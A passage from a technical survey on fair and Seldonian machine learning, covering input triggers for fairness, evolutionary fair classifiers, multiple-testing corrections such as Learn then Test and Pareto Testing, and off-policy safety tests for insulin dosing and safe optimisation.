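0.30a + 0.40b = 0.65

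0.20a + 0.60b = 0.60

which gives a = 1.5 and b = 0.5. If p is the predicted probability of a high income, the best decision is "high" whenever 1.5p exceeds 0.5(1 − p), or p > 0.25. With only one pair of weights, the method is another way of finding a threshold.

The method can do better than a single threshold by using different weights for different clusters of people. The clusters in the experiment used features such as type of employer and whether a person was recorded as a husband or a wife. In cross-validation, the clusters improved the score by about 1% over a single pair of weights, which is roughly the same size as the method's advantage over the threshold search. But "husband" and "wife" nearly reveal gender, so a lender that may not use gender might not be allowed to use these clusters either.

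The real metric is not a weighted sum, so the method repeats the calculation several times, each time using classifiers close to the current one. The final classifier chooses at random among the results of these rounds, so the same person could receive different decisions on different days. Perrone and colleagues consider such randomness a practical drawback of several fairness methods.

Another option is to change the model's inputs. In *Fairness Reprogramming*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) added the same "trigger" to every input of a fixed model. The trigger was a few words at the end of a text, or a patch or coloured border on an image. They optimised it to keep predictions accurate while making it hard to infer a person's group from them. They argue that a trigger strongly associated with one group hides the real signs of group membership. For example, triggers for a model that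 detects toxic comments contained many religious words.

The main version needs the model's gradients. On CelebA, a collection of face photographs, the original model predicted hair colour with 96.1% accuracy and had an equalized-odds gap between men and women of 0.231. A border trigger reduced the gap to 0.167 and accuracy to 95.1%. The equalized-odds gap adds up differences in error rates, so it is not directly comparable with the gaps above.

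The team also built a version for models that a user can only query. It estimates the gradients from the model's answers to slightly different inputs, using 30 queries for each estimate. This version still made the predictions fairer, but much less accurate. The researchers suggest that more queries and a better way of estimating gradients might help.

A user could instead train a similar model, optimise the trigger on that model and apply the trigger to the original. This worked about equally well when the two models differed only in their random starting point. When both the architecture and the task differed, the trigger still improved fairness but reduced accuracy more.

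### Evolving the models themselves

Some researchers replace the training program with an evolutionary one, which can produce models that the original program never could. This does not help a bank that has to keep its vendor's program.

In *Genetic programming approaches to learning fair classifiers*, La Cava and Moore (2020) evolved formulas that turn a person's data into new features, which a logistic regression uses to make a prediction. Evolution changes the formulas' structure, and gradient descent adjusts the numbers inside them.

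The researchers tried several ways of choosing the parents of each new generation. In one, NSGA-II sorted the models by their overall loss and by the average gap between that loss and the loss in simple groups, such as women or people of a certain age. This average does not cover combinations of groups. Checking every combination for every model in every generation would take too long, so they also adapted a method called lexicase selection to choose parents.

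1. Start with the whole population and pick a group at random.
2. Toss a coin to decide whether to judge the models by their loss on this group or by how far that loss is from their overall loss.
3. Keep only the models whose result is within a tolerance of the best. The tolerance is the median distance of the results from their own median.
4. Repeat with another random group until one model is left. If several are left when the groups run out, choose one at random.

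Suppose four models have losses of 0.10, 0.11, 0.20 and 0.30 on women. The median is 0.155 and the tolerance is 0.05, so the two models with losses up to 0.15 stay. If the next group is people over 60, and the two remaining models have losses of 0.25 and 0.15 on them, the tolerance is again 0.05 and only the second model stays. That model does well on both women and people over 60, without the method having to define "women over 60" as a group. The method selects each parent using a different random order of groups, so models that do well on difficult combinations have a chance of being selected.

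La Cava and Moore compared six versions of their program with two versions of GerryFair, using the same four data sets as La Cava's later study and 50 random divisions of each. All six produced better trade-offs than GerryFair on every data set, judged by median hypervolume on test data. However, random search, which returned the 100 models of the initial population without any evolution, ranked best overall and did significantly better than every other method except ordinary lexicase selection. The full evolutionary runs trained about 100 times as many models.

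Neither of the new ideas clearly helped. Lexicase selection on groups did about as well as ordinary lexicase selection on individual people, and NSGA-II with the fairness objective did no better than a basic method that ignores fairness. La Cava and Moore could not explain why random search did so well, but they suggest that overfitting may be partly responsible. Evolution can overfit both accuracy and fairness, and the group a model treats worst in the training data may not be the one it treats worst in the test data. Random search may have suffered less because it never selects models for their results. The data sets were also small, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

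Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Unfairness via Evolutionary Multi-objective Ensemble Learning*, evolved small neural networks to optimize up to nine objectives. In the largest experiment, these were the classification loss and eight fairness measures. In each generation, their algorithm mixed the weights of existing networks, added random changes, trained the results briefly by gradient descent, and selected networks by their scores on validation data. The researchers then combined the best networks into an ensemble that averages their predictions.

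They compared this ensemble with five existing ones on 15 data sets, using the geometric mean of the error rate and the eight fairness measures, where lower is better. Their ensemble did better on 11 of them. On COMPAS it scored 0.072, while the others scored between 0.099 and 0.133, but on Adult it scored 0.192, while the others scored between 0.112 and 0.128. The geometric mean favors methods with uneven results, because a single value near zero can pull the whole score down.

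No method was best on all 17 measures (accuracy and 16 kinds of fairness). The researchers' own ensembles ranked first on 11 of the fairness measures but not on accuracy. On three data sets, the trade-offs on test data worsened as evolution continued. The researchers suggest overfitting as a possible reason on the small Student data set, one of the three.

### Why a Pareto front is not a guarantee

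Non-dominated sorting ranks models by estimates from a sample, so it favours models whose estimates look good by chance, just as candidate selection does. If many models have the same measured error and the same true gap, the one whose measured gap happens to be smallest dominates all the others and is alone in front 1, a place it would probably lose on new data.

The fronts in these experiments shrank on new data. In a typical run on Adult in La Cava and Moore's study, only a fraction of each method's 100 models were still Pareto-optimal on the half of the data held out for testing. La Cava saw the same in 2023. Models can drop off a front because of errors in their measured accuracy as well as their measured fairness, so the shrinkage does not show how many would break a particular fairness limit.

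The user also has to choose a model from the front, and some of the choices are useless. A classifier that gives everyone the same answer can stay on a front even if it is very inaccurate. In a smaller experiment with three objectives, Zhang, Liu and colleagues produced fronts for data on customer payment defaults. The most accurate models were right 82% of the time on average. Those with the lowest individual unfairness, a measure of how unequally a model's errors benefit different people, were right only 22% of the time.

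The user can deal with the statistical problem by choosing one model from the front and giving it a safety test on data that neither the search nor the training program has used. The user can do the same with a model from FairBO, searched weights, a new threshold or a trigger.

The user should consider this test when choosing a model. Suppose the limit on the gap is 0.15 and the safety data contain 500 people from each group, as in the earlier loan example. The margin is then about 0.06, so a model needs a gap below about 0.09 in the safety data to pass. Model B from the table of six has a measured gap of 0.12, and if that is also its true gap, it will probably fail. Model C, with a gap of 0.04, will probably pass, but its error is 0.24, compared with 0.20 for B. If the user picks B and it fails, testing C on the same data would require a correction for the extra test.

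## Can several candidates be tested on the same held-out data?

When a Seldonian algorithm returns No Solution Found (NSF), a user may want to change a setting, run the search again and test the new model on the same safety data. Each extra test gives an unacceptable model another chance to pass by luck, so the overall failure rate can rise above δ. A user can safely test several models on the same data only if they use a stricter test for each one or choose the order of the tests beforehand.

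### Retrying after NSF

Suppose a lender's search keeps proposing unacceptable models, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, as in the earlier example without a data split. The chance that at least one passes grows with each model tested.

| Models tested | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one passes | 5% | 10% | 23% | 40% | 64% |

Successive models are often similar, so they tend to pass or fail together, which makes the increase smaller. But a user who sees that a model missed the limit by 0.01 can adjust the next one to suit the safety data, which makes the increase larger.

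Reusing test data does less damage when the aim is only to compare accuracy. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) trained 36,000 models and chose settings using either the test data or separate validation data. Choosing on the test data inflated accuracy, but the average inflation was smaller than the normal variation between runs in 20 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark. On the image benchmark CIFAR-10, the two methods did equally well in 48% of runs, nearly always because they chose the same setting.

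A safety test is more sensitive to reuse of the held-out data because it has a pass mark. A model exactly at the unfairness limit has a 5% chance of passing. If reuse lowers its measured unfairness by half a standard error, that chance rises to about 13%.

### Dividing δ among the models

A user who plans to test l models can test each one at δ/l. By the union bound, the probability that any unacceptable model passes is then at most l × δ/l = δ. This method is called the Bonferroni correction.

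Thomas and colleagues used this approach in 2017 for the insulin problem. The user supplies l alternatives to the current way of choosing doses, and their reinforcement-learning algorithm tests all of them on the same records. It needs no candidate data because it doesn't search for a candidate. It uses δ/(l + 1) for each bound because the performance of the current method also needs a bound. It returns the alternative with the best predicted performance among those that pass. Thomas and colleagues recommend this approach only when l is small, for example when the user has a few ideas for improving a treatment.

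The union bound also covers retrying if the user sets the maximum number of attempts in advance and learns nothing from a failed test except that the model failed. The user could then list all the models before the first test, each to be tried only if the ones before it fail. The safety data don't influence this list, so the argument above applies. It no longer applies if the user sees the calculated bounds, because the next model can then depend on how narrowly the last one failed.

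A user who doesn't want to set a maximum can test the first model at δ/2, the second at δ/4, the third at δ/8 and so on. These shares never add up to more than δ.

### Using fresh data for each attempt

If each attempt uses new safety data, the user can study all earlier results before choosing the next model. The earlier safety data become part of the candidate data, so the proof for a single candidate applies again.

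However, this limits the failure rate only for each attempt. A lender who collects fresh data 20 times and proposes an unacceptable model each time still has a 64% chance that at least one passes. To limit the error over the whole series, the lender must also divide δ among the attempts.

*Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) describes a method that repeatedly updates a policy, with a guarantee that applies only to each attempt separately. This is reasonable if each update is a separate decision, but not if the user keeps trying until a policy passes.

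The paper also describes how old test data can influence a new candidate indirectly. The first safety test determines which policy runs next, and that policy generates new data. If the search uses the new data to choose the second candidate, and the second test includes the first round's test data, the second candidate is no longer independent of the data used to test it.

Splitting the safety data is usually a poor substitute for collecting more. With ten parts, each test has a tenth of the data and a margin about 3.2 times as wide. Testing ten models on all the data at δ/10 widens the margin by about 40% in the loan example below, and it keeps the total chance of error across the ten tests to at most δ.

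### Testing in a fixed order

Fixed-sequence testing uses the full δ for each test. The user chooses an order for the models without looking at the safety data, tests them one at a time in that order and stops at the first failure. The user may then return any model that passed.

To see why this works, suppose the third model is the first unacceptable one in the testing order. If it fails, testing stops and no unacceptable model has passed. An error can therefore occur only if the third model passes, which happens with probability at most δ. This bound holds however many models come later.

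In this method, the user continues after a pass and stops after a failure, so the order should start with the models most likely to pass and move towards more accurate but riskier ones. Someone retrying after NSF instead continues after a failure and stops after a pass.

For example, a lender has ten models and safety data on 500 people from each group. The limit on the approval gap is 0.15 and δ is 0.05. The lender has used the candidate data to order the models from the smallest expected gap to the largest. It would test each model at 0.005 with the union bound, or at 0.05 with a fixed sequence. The t interval from the earlier loan example gives margins of about 0.089 and 0.062, respectively.

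| Model | Error | Gap in safety data | Upper bound on gap, δ = 0.005 | Upper bound on gap, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.240 | 0.020 | 0.109 | 0.082 |
| 2 | 0.234 | 0.030 | 0.119 | 0.092 |
| 3 | 0.228 | 0.040 | 0.129 | 0.102 |
| 4 | 0.221 | 0.055 | 0.144 | 0.117 |
| 5 | 0.215 | 0.068 | 0.157 | 0.130 |
| 6 | 0.208 | 0.080 | 0.169 | 0.142 |
| 7 | 0.202 | 0.095 | 0.184 | 0.157 |
| 8 | 0.199 | 0.085 | 0.174 | 0.147 |
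| 9 | 0.190 | 0.110 | 0.199 | 0.172 |
| 10 | 0.180 | 0.130 | 0.219 | 0.192 |

With the union bound, models 1 to 4 pass and the lender can use model 4, with an error of 0.221. With the fixed sequence, models 1 to 6 pass and the lender can use model 6, with an error of 0.208. Testing stops at model 7, so the lender can't use model 8, even though its bound is below the limit.

The result of a fixed sequence depends heavily on the order of the models. If the lender had started with model 10, the most accurate, the sequence would have ended immediately with NSF. The union bound would still have allowed model 4, but its margin grows with the number of models, to about 0.11 for 100 models and 0.13 for 1,000. With 1,000 models, only those with a measured gap of about 0.02 or less would pass.

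### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) turns these ideas into a general four-step method for choosing a model's settings, such as the score at which it approves an applicant.

1. Make a list of settings without using the safety data (which they call calibration data).
2. Calculate a p-value for each setting. This is the smallest δ at which the setting would pass its own test.
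3. Apply the union bound, a fixed sequence or another method that limits the probability of certifying even one unacceptable setting to δ.
4. Choose any certified setting. If there are none, return nothing.

Step 4 can reuse the same data to choose among the certified settings. With probability at least 1 − δ, all of them are acceptable, so any method of choosing will pick an acceptable one.

The list of candidates can come from any search. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) state this explicitly in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, giving random search, Bayesian optimisation and evolutionary strategies as examples. A user could therefore certify models from FairBO or a genetic algorithm this way, as long as neither the search nor the training used the safety data.

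When each safety record is either a failure or not, the p-value can be exact. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) uses such p-values with a fixed sequence to decide when a reasoning model can stop early. If a setting fails on k of n cases and the limit is α, the p-value is

p = Pr(a binomial variable with n trials and success probability α is at most k).

This would also prevent the error in the earlier tumour example, where a network that missed none of 1,000 malignant tumours passed the t test. With a limit of 0.1%, its p-value is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.37, which is above 0.05. To pass, it would need to miss none of 2,995 malignant tumours.

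Learn then Test can handle several constraints without dividing δ among them. It uses the largest of a setting's p-values for the separate constraints, so a setting must pass every test to be accepted. A setting that breaks a constraint has at most a δ chance of being accepted, because it would have to pass the test for that constraint. By the same reasoning, an algorithm that tests one candidate on two constraints at 0.1 each, and requires it to pass both tests, has at most a 10% chance of breaking either constraint, rather than the 20% given in the second section.

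Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe compromises between the union bound and a single sequence. One starts several sequences at different points and divides δ equally among them. Another is sequential graphical testing, which gives each setting a share of δ. When a setting passes, its share goes to other settings the user linked to it in advance.

### How much difference does the correction make?

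Farzaneh and Simeone tested Learn then Test on an image classifier with 12 possible settings, an error limit of 20% and δ = 0.2. Choosing the setting with the lowest measured error broke the limit in 53% of runs, while Learn then Test with the union bound did so in 3%.

Their version of Learn then Test also picks the certified setting with the lowest measured error, and the setting with the lowest error always has the smallest p-value. If each run followed these rules, the two methods could differ only when Learn then Test certified nothing. Its lower failure rate would then come from returning no setting in those runs, not from finding better settings.

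*Faster Block-Diffusion Serving with Distribution-Free Risk Guarantees* (2026) isolates the effect of the correction more clearly. It uses Holm's method, a refinement of the union bound, to test 50 configurations for speeding up a language model. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with δ/50, the next with δ/49 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Under the strictest of three risk limits, the configuration chosen with the correction had a speed gain of 65.4%, compared with 68.4% for the one chosen without it. Under the other two limits, all 50 configurations passed and the correction did not reduce the speed gain.

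Some methods can test several candidates less strictly because they give a weaker guarantee. They limit the false discovery rate, which is the average share of certified settings that are unacceptable. Farzaneh and Simeone describe one that uses a graph of which settings are likely to be more reliable. When they applied it to 100 prompts for a language model that judges film reviews, it found shorter certified prompts than Learn then Test or Pareto Testing. But limiting the share of unacceptable settings doesn't limit the chance of choosing one. If every run certified ten prompts and one was unacceptable, the false discovery rate would be 10%, but a user who wanted the shortest prompt would choose the unacceptable one every time if it were always the shortest.

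### Pareto Testing

A fixed sequence of tests needs a good order, which is hard to find when there are thousands of settings. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) uses one part of the data to find the order and another to run the tests.

1. On the first part, search for a Pareto front that covers both the constrained objectives and those the user merely wants to improve.
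2. Calculate p-values for the settings on the front, still using the first part, and order them from smallest to largest.
3. On the second part, test the settings in this order at the full δ and stop at the first failure.
4. Among those that passed, choose the best on the unconstrained objectives.

The order is independent of the test data, so the argument for a fixed sequence applies. An inaccurate front can lead to a poor choice or to no choice, but it can't raise the failure rate above δ.

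Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues used Pareto Testing to reduce the computation needed to run BERT, a language model, by skipping some of its layers, attention heads and input words. With 6,480 combinations of settings and δ = 0.1, the union bound would have required testing each combination at a level of about 0.000015, while Pareto Testing allowed every combination in its sequence to be tested at 0.1.

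The experiments limited the loss of accuracy and were repeated on 50 to 100 random splits of the data. Among the methods with a guarantee, Pareto Testing found the settings that needed the least computation, on all five text classification tasks and at every limit. One of the other methods also learned its testing order from separate data, but it considered only the p-values, not the amount of computation. In the tests that measured violations, every method with a guarantee broke the limit less than 10% of the time, while testing each setting at δ = 0.1 without a correction broke it at least 10% of the time.

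A black-box optimiser can also search for the front. ParEGO, a form of Bayesian optimisation for several objectives, gave reasonable results after 50 evaluations, although checking all 6,480 combinations found settings that needed less computation at some limits. The experiments didn't involve fairness, but the same procedure could test the fronts of fair models from the previous section.

### Testing as the data arrive

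All these methods assume that the safety data are complete before testing starts. If a user checks an ordinary p-value after every new batch and stops when it is small enough, the error rate rises, just as it does when the user tests extra candidates.

Adaptive Learn then Test, introduced in 2024, avoids this by treating the test as a series of bets. *Conformal Calibration* (2025) compares it to testing whether a roulette wheel is fair: someone who makes money on average has shown that it is not. For each setting, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit and bets that the setting's risk is below the limit α. Each new record changes the gambler's wealth to

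new wealth = old wealth × (1 + μ(α − loss))

where the loss is between 0 and 1 and μ is the size of the bet. If the true risk is above α, the gambler loses money on average, and the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The user can therefore check the result after every record and decide whether to continue.

Suppose the limit is a 10% rate of harm, μ is 0.5 and δ is 0.05. Each record without harm multiplies the wealth by 1.05, and each record with harm multiplies it by 0.55. The setting passes when the wealth reaches 20, which takes 62 records if none shows harm. This bet lets the tester stop or continue at any time, but an exact binomial test with a sample size fixed in advance would need only 29 records in the same case.

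The method can also save data by testing promising settings more often. Farzaneh and Simeone used it on 20 settings for a simulated wireless network, with one simulation per round. In three-quarters of the rounds, they tested the uncertified setting with the most wealth, and in the rest they tested an uncertified setting chosen at random. With δ divided among the 20 settings, the method took about 335 rounds to certify half as many acceptable settings as purely random choice certified in 2,000 rounds.

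### One candidate or a sequence?

The standard Seldonian algorithm tests a sequence of one candidate. Adding riskier models after that candidate would use no more of δ and could not make NSF more likely, because the algorithm would test them only if that candidate passed. Adding a safer model to the start of the sequence could make NSF less likely.

In the earlier example, a model that only just meets the standard search's doubled margin has a 95% chance of passing. Suppose the search instead produces three models that only just meet the requirement with 3, 2 and 1.5 times the margin. Their separate chances of passing are about 99.95%, 95% and 80%. Testing them in that order leads to NSF about once in 2,000 runs instead of once in 20. In 75% to 80% of runs, all three pass and the user can choose the third, which will usually be the most accurate. The failure rate may be closer to δ than with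 a single cautious candidate, but it can't exceed δ.

This takes more computation, because the search has to produce several models. The user also has to fix the models, their order and δ before seeing any results from the safety data. *When to Forget* (2026) builds this requirement into the software that decides which parts of an AI agent's working context to compress or delete. The software uses development data to order 45 candidate rules, then tests them in that order on separate data. It cannot skip a failed test, even if the rule made no changes in the test sample. If no rule that makes changes passes, the agent keeps its whole context.

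## How can a policy be checked when trying it out could do harm?

A safety test limits the chance that a hospital adopts a harmful dosing policy, but it does not protect the patients on whom the hospital tries other policies during the search. "Safe" can therefore mean either that the final policy is acceptable or that the hospital never tries an unacceptable one.

A lender can score thousands of loan models on recorded applicants without affecting anyone. A dosing policy is harder to score because it changes what happens to the patient, and the records show only what followed the doses the patient actually took.

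Seldonian methods use those records to estimate how a new policy would perform, which is called off-policy evaluation. No patient is treated under the new policy until it has passed the safety test. Other methods try new settings on real patients or machines but restrict which settings they try.

### Estimating a new policy's results from old records

Suppose a patient's old policy chose at random each day between a standard dose (80% of days) and a reduced dose (20%). A new policy would choose the standard dose on 40% of days and the reduced dose on 60%. Importance sampling gives each recorded day a weight:

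weight = (probability of the recorded dose under the new policy) / (its probability under the old policy)

| | Standard dose | Reduced dose |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, old policy | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Probability, new policy | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Weight | 0.5 | 3 |
| Days in the records | 800 | 200 |
| Days with low blood sugar | 80 | 8 |
| The same days, weighted | 40 | 24 |

The weighted total is 64 bad days in 1,000, so the estimate for the new policy is 6.4%, compared with 8.8% under the old one. The estimate is right on average, but it is noisier than a live trial because each bad day on the reduced dose counts three times. The 1,000 old records give an estimate about as precise as 680 days of using the new policy would.

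These records also give an estimate of g, the new policy's rate of bad days minus the old policy's. A bad day on the standard dose contributes 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, a bad day on the reduced dose contributes 3 − 1 = 2, and days that weren't bad contribute 0. The average is −0.024. With δ = 0.05, Student's t adds a margin of 0.012, so the upper bound on g is −0.012 and the new policy passes.

Thomas and colleagues' published algorithm is stricter. It calculates a separate bound for each policy and accepts the new one only if its worst plausible result is at least as good as the old policy's best plausible result. In this example, the new policy's rate could be as high as 8.2% and the old one's as low as 7.0%, so the algorithm would return NSF.

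Importance sampling works only for actions that the old policy sometimes took. Suppose another policy would use the standard dose half the time and an untried dose the other half. The estimate would be 5%, all of it from the standard dose, even if the untried dose caused low blood sugar every day. Thomas and colleagues therefore require that the old policy could have taken every action the new one might take. They also point out that if the patient has always used the same settings, the records contain no evidence about any others. Somebody must therefore vary the treatment while collecting the data, and part of the risk falls in that period.

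### Why long sequences of decisions are harder

When a record contains several decisions, its weight is the product of their individual weights. In the example, the average squared weight for one decision is 0.8 × 0.5² + 0.2 × 3² = 2. If the decisions are independent, the average squared weight for T decisions is 2^T, which is 8 for three decisions and 1,024 for ten.

Dividing the number of records by this average gives roughly the effective number of records. With ten decisions in each, 1,000 records count as about one. A typical record has eight standard doses and two reduced ones, so its weight is 0.5⁸ × 3², or about 0.035. A record with ten reduced doses would have a weight of 59,049, but the old policy would almost never produce one. The margin from Hoeffding's inequality is enormous because it depends on this largest possible weight.

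Thomas and colleagues avoid the product by randomising whole policies instead of single doses. At the start of each day, the system draws the settings of a dose calculator at random and keeps them all day. Each day then has one weight, however many meals the patient eats. This works only if the past data came from such random draws with known probabilities.

### The simulated diabetes experiment

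The experiment used a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials in preclinical testing. The simulated patient ate three meals a day of random size at random times. Before each meal, the calculator set the insulin dose:

dose = (blood sugar − 108)/CF + (grams of carbohydrate)/CR

Someone has to adjust the settings CF and CR for each patient. For a blood sugar of 168 mg/dL and a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate, CF = 12 and CR = 10 give 5 + 6 = 11 units of insulin. Lower settings give more insulin, and too much insulin causes low blood sugar, which can lead to confusion, coma or death.

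The old policy drew CR between 8.5 and 11 and CF between 10 and 15. The objective penalised high and low blood sugar, counting low deviations twice as much as equally large high ones. The constraint was that the new policy must not increase the prevalence of low blood sugar, weighted by severity, with δ = 0.05.

The candidates came from an automatic scheme, not from CMA-ES or any other optimiser. The scheme divided the range of settings into 27 overlapping rectangles, each covering a quarter of the range, and each candidate policy would draw its settings from one rectangle. With 27 candidates, the union bound from the previous section gave each bound an error probability of 0.05/28, or about 0.002.

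This design also made the importance sampling unusually easy. The algorithm drops the days whose settings fall outside a candidate's rectangle and rescales the weights of the rest, which in this design makes them all 1. Each estimate is therefore a simple average over the remaining days, roughly one in four.

Thomas and colleagues reduced the noise further with a control variate. The method subtracts an approximate model's prediction for each day and adds back the model's average prediction, so that ordinary variation between days partly cancels out. The model was poor enough that the settings it predicted would work best would have caused frequent low blood sugar, but such errors do not bias the estimate.

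The baseline for comparison used the same estimates and candidates as the algorithm, but it had no safety test and always chose the candidate with the best predicted score. Each method ran 200 times for each amount of data.

| | Seldonian algorithm | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Returned a new policy | Sometimes after one month of data, always after about five | Always |
| Increased low blood sugar | Never | Often, when it had little data |

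The baseline's objective already penalised low blood sugar, but the penalty alone did not prevent the harm. With little data, the baseline sometimes chose a policy that was worse even by its own objective. After about 75 days of data, the baseline was safe at least 95% of the time, and the Seldonian algorithm began to return policies frequently at about the same point. Thomas and colleagues conclude that the guarantee required little extra data here. But a doctor without a simulator could not know when the baseline had become safe.

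Zero failures in 200 runs is good evidence that the failure rate was below 5%. Without the control variate there were some failures, but the rate was still well below the limit. In 32 runs for each of the simulator's ten adults, the Seldonian algorithm's failure rate again stayed well below 5% under several definitions of harm, while the baseline often failed.

The new policies reduced the time with low blood sugar but often increased the time with high blood sugar, which the constraint did not cover. When Thomas and colleagues constrained high blood sugar instead, the algorithm returned NSF in all 32 runs because every candidate would have either increased the time with high blood sugar or lowered the overall score. From a much worse starting range, the algorithm found policies that reduced both problems.

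The old policy was fairly easy to beat. Its range included settings near CR = 8.5 that caused frequent low blood sugar, so a candidate could meet the constraint by avoiding them. But the patient had to spend days on those settings to produce the records. Thomas and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of principle and say that a clinical version would need a more sophisticated calculator, for example one that accounts for insulin still active from earlier injections.

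### RobinHood: evolutionary search on stored decisions

Metevier, Giguere and colleagues used evolutionary search in *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (2019). Their algorithm, RobinHood, is for contextual bandits, which are problems where each person receives one decision and the records show only the result of the action taken. A bank, for example, learns whether an approved applicant repays but not whether a refused one would have. Because each record contains a single decision, there is no product of weights.

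RobinHood uses CMA-ES to search for a policy's parameters and importance sampling to estimate its reward. As in other Seldonian searches, it doubles the margins when predicting the result of the safety test. According to the paper's appendix, *Constructing Constraint Objectives for Common Fairness Definitions*, 40% of the training records go to the search and 60% to the safety test. The loan and criminal-justice experiments used 40% of all the data for training, so the search would get 160 of 1,000 loan records and the safety test 240.

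Metevier and colleagues tested RobinHood on a tutoring system, using data from their own user study; on loan approval, using the German Credit data; and on predicting reoffending, using data released by the news organisation ProPublica. In each case it produced fair policies that performed about as well as those from other bandit algorithms, including some that learn from live decisions.

Users can build their own fairness constraint from group rates, using addition, multiplication, division, absolute values and maximums. The appendix's formula for equalized odds is wrong, because it subtracts one group's true positive rate from the other group's false positive rate. The lender with perfect foresight from the first section satisfies equalized odds exactly, but this formula would give that lender the largest possible violation.

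The appendix also proves that RobinHood's chance of returning NSF approaches zero as the amount of data grows, if there is an acceptable policy that is not exactly at the limit.

1. The confidence interval for each rate shrinks towards the true rate, so the predicted bound for each policy approaches its true g.
2. With enough data, the search correctly predicts that the acceptable policy will pass, and scores it by its estimated reward.
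3. Policies that are unacceptable, or too close to the limit, eventually score below the barrier.
4. The candidate is therefore almost certain to be acceptable with some room to spare.
5. The margin in the safety test eventually becomes smaller than that room, and the candidate passes.

The proof assumes, among other things, that g changes continuously with the rates and that the reward estimates converge to the true rewards. It also assumes that the search will find a policy above the barrier whenever one exists, which CMA-ES doesn't guarantee. The proof doesn't give the number of records a user would need. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) argues that RobinHood's black-box search is hard to apply to large data sets with many features.

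### Searching by live trials

Sometimes a patient or machine has used too few settings to leave useful records. Safe optimisation tries settings live and has to avoid unsafe ones from the start. *Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2022) defines the problem by a safety limit and two inputs from the user. These are safe seeds, which are settings already known to be safe, and a safety budget, which is the number of unsafe trials the search may make. The budget is usually zero in medicine, but an engineer with five spare drones might accept a few crashes.

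SafeOpt, a Bayesian optimisation method from 2015, infers which untried settings are safe from how quickly the risk can change. Suppose a spinal stimulator set to 2 milliamps has a harm score of at most 3, the limit is 5, and the score can rise by at most 4 per milliamp. Then every current within

(5 − 3)/4 = 0.5 milliamps

of the known one is safe. The 4 is a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how steeply a function can change. SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process to put an upper bound on the harm at settings it has already judged safe, and draws such a region around each. It then considers the settings in the region that might be the best or might help to extend the region, and tries the one whose result is most uncertain.

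The safety of the search and the size of its steps both depend on the constant. If the score could actually rise by 8 per milliamp, a current of 2.5 milliamps might have a score of 7. If the user assumed 40, the search could move only 0.05 milliamps at a time.

Berkenkamp and colleagues developed a related method for tuning robot controllers. It applies the constraint to the settings it tries as well as to the final result. Thomas and colleagues class the method as quasi-Seldonian.

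Kim and colleagues compared four versions of SafeOpt with two evolutionary algorithms on problems with two parameters. They ran each algorithm 20 times, with 100 trials per run. One evolutionary algorithm ignored safety, and the other used "violation avoidance", which rejects a new setting if the nearest one already tried was unsafe.

The two versions that used a Lipschitz constant reached the optimum efficiently on a problem with a single peak and 95% of the settings unsafe, even when the first unsafe trial ended the run. But they got stuck at poor settings on a problem with four peaks. Kim and colleagues had calculated the constant from the steepest slope anywhere in the search space, and the slopes at the edges were much steeper than those in the safe regions.

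On the second problem, the evolutionary algorithms often found better settings but generally made more unsafe trials. With a safety budget of zero, violation avoidance did very badly there because its first failure usually came early. When all the safe seeds lay around one isolated peak, no algorithm reached a better peak. Doing so would have meant crossing the unsafe settings in between, which the methods are supposed to avoid.

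### CMA-ES with a safe region

The method in *CMA-ES for Safe Optimization*, called safe CMA-ES, estimates the Lipschitz constant as it goes.

1. Start at the best safe seed, with a step size small enough that about 90% of the first draws should fall in the region around it that the method considers safe.
2. Draw new settings as in ordinary CMA-ES.
3. Around each recent safe setting, calculate the radius (limit − measured risk)/L, where L is the current estimate of the constant.
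4. If a draw falls outside all of these regions, move it in a straight line to the edge of the nearest one.
5. Try the settings and update the search distribution.
6. Fit a Gaussian process to the results of the last five generations and use its steepest slope as the new estimate of L.

The method measures distances in units of the current search distribution. If the risk rises a thousand times faster in one direction than in another, a single constant in the original units would force tiny steps everywhere. Once CMA-ES has adapted its distribution to the problem, the slopes in different directions are more alike and the safe region is larger.

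Two corrections raise L when the estimate may be too low. The first applies while there are few results. The second multiplies L by 10^ν after a generation in which a share ν of the trials was unsafe. For example, if two of eight trials are unsafe, L rises by a factor of 1.8 and every radius shrinks by 44%. The second correction's factor falls again after generations without unsafe trials.

Uchida, Hamano and colleagues tested their method on standard mathematical functions with 5 and 20 parameters, using ten safe seeds and 50 runs per problem. In one set of tests, a setting counted as unsafe if it did worse than half of all random settings. With 5 parameters, more than 75% of the runs had no unsafe trials. With 20 parameters, the search made unsafe trials on two functions in the early generations, probably because the Gaussian process had too few results to estimate the slopes. It made none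 in later generations.

In another set of tests, one parameter had to stay at or below zero, and the best setting was exactly on that limit. The method's median number of unsafe trials was zero on every function, while ordinary CMA-ES and versions with violation avoidance or an augmented Lagrangian kept making more. But the method was slower, needing almost twice as many trials on the hardest function. On the simplest function, overestimating L made the first steps smaller than necessary and delayed progress.

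SafeOpt was too slow for a full comparison because it searches over a grid, and five parameters with 20 points each give a grid of 3.2 million points. A version that replaces the grid with a swarm of moving points made little progress on the harder functions.

These results do not provide a Seldonian guarantee, because the method does not limit the probability of an unsafe trial to a chosen δ. The method also assumes that each trial measures the risk exactly, which is unrealistic for a patient, since one good day does not show that a dose is safe. Finally, it requires a finite Lipschitz constant, which a step function such as a measured approval rate does not have.

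### Limiting how far a new policy departs from the old one

*Conformal Policy Control* starts from a policy whose risk is known to be acceptable and a new one that may not be. Instead of accepting or rejecting the new policy, the method blends the two. For each action a, the blended policy's probability is proportional to

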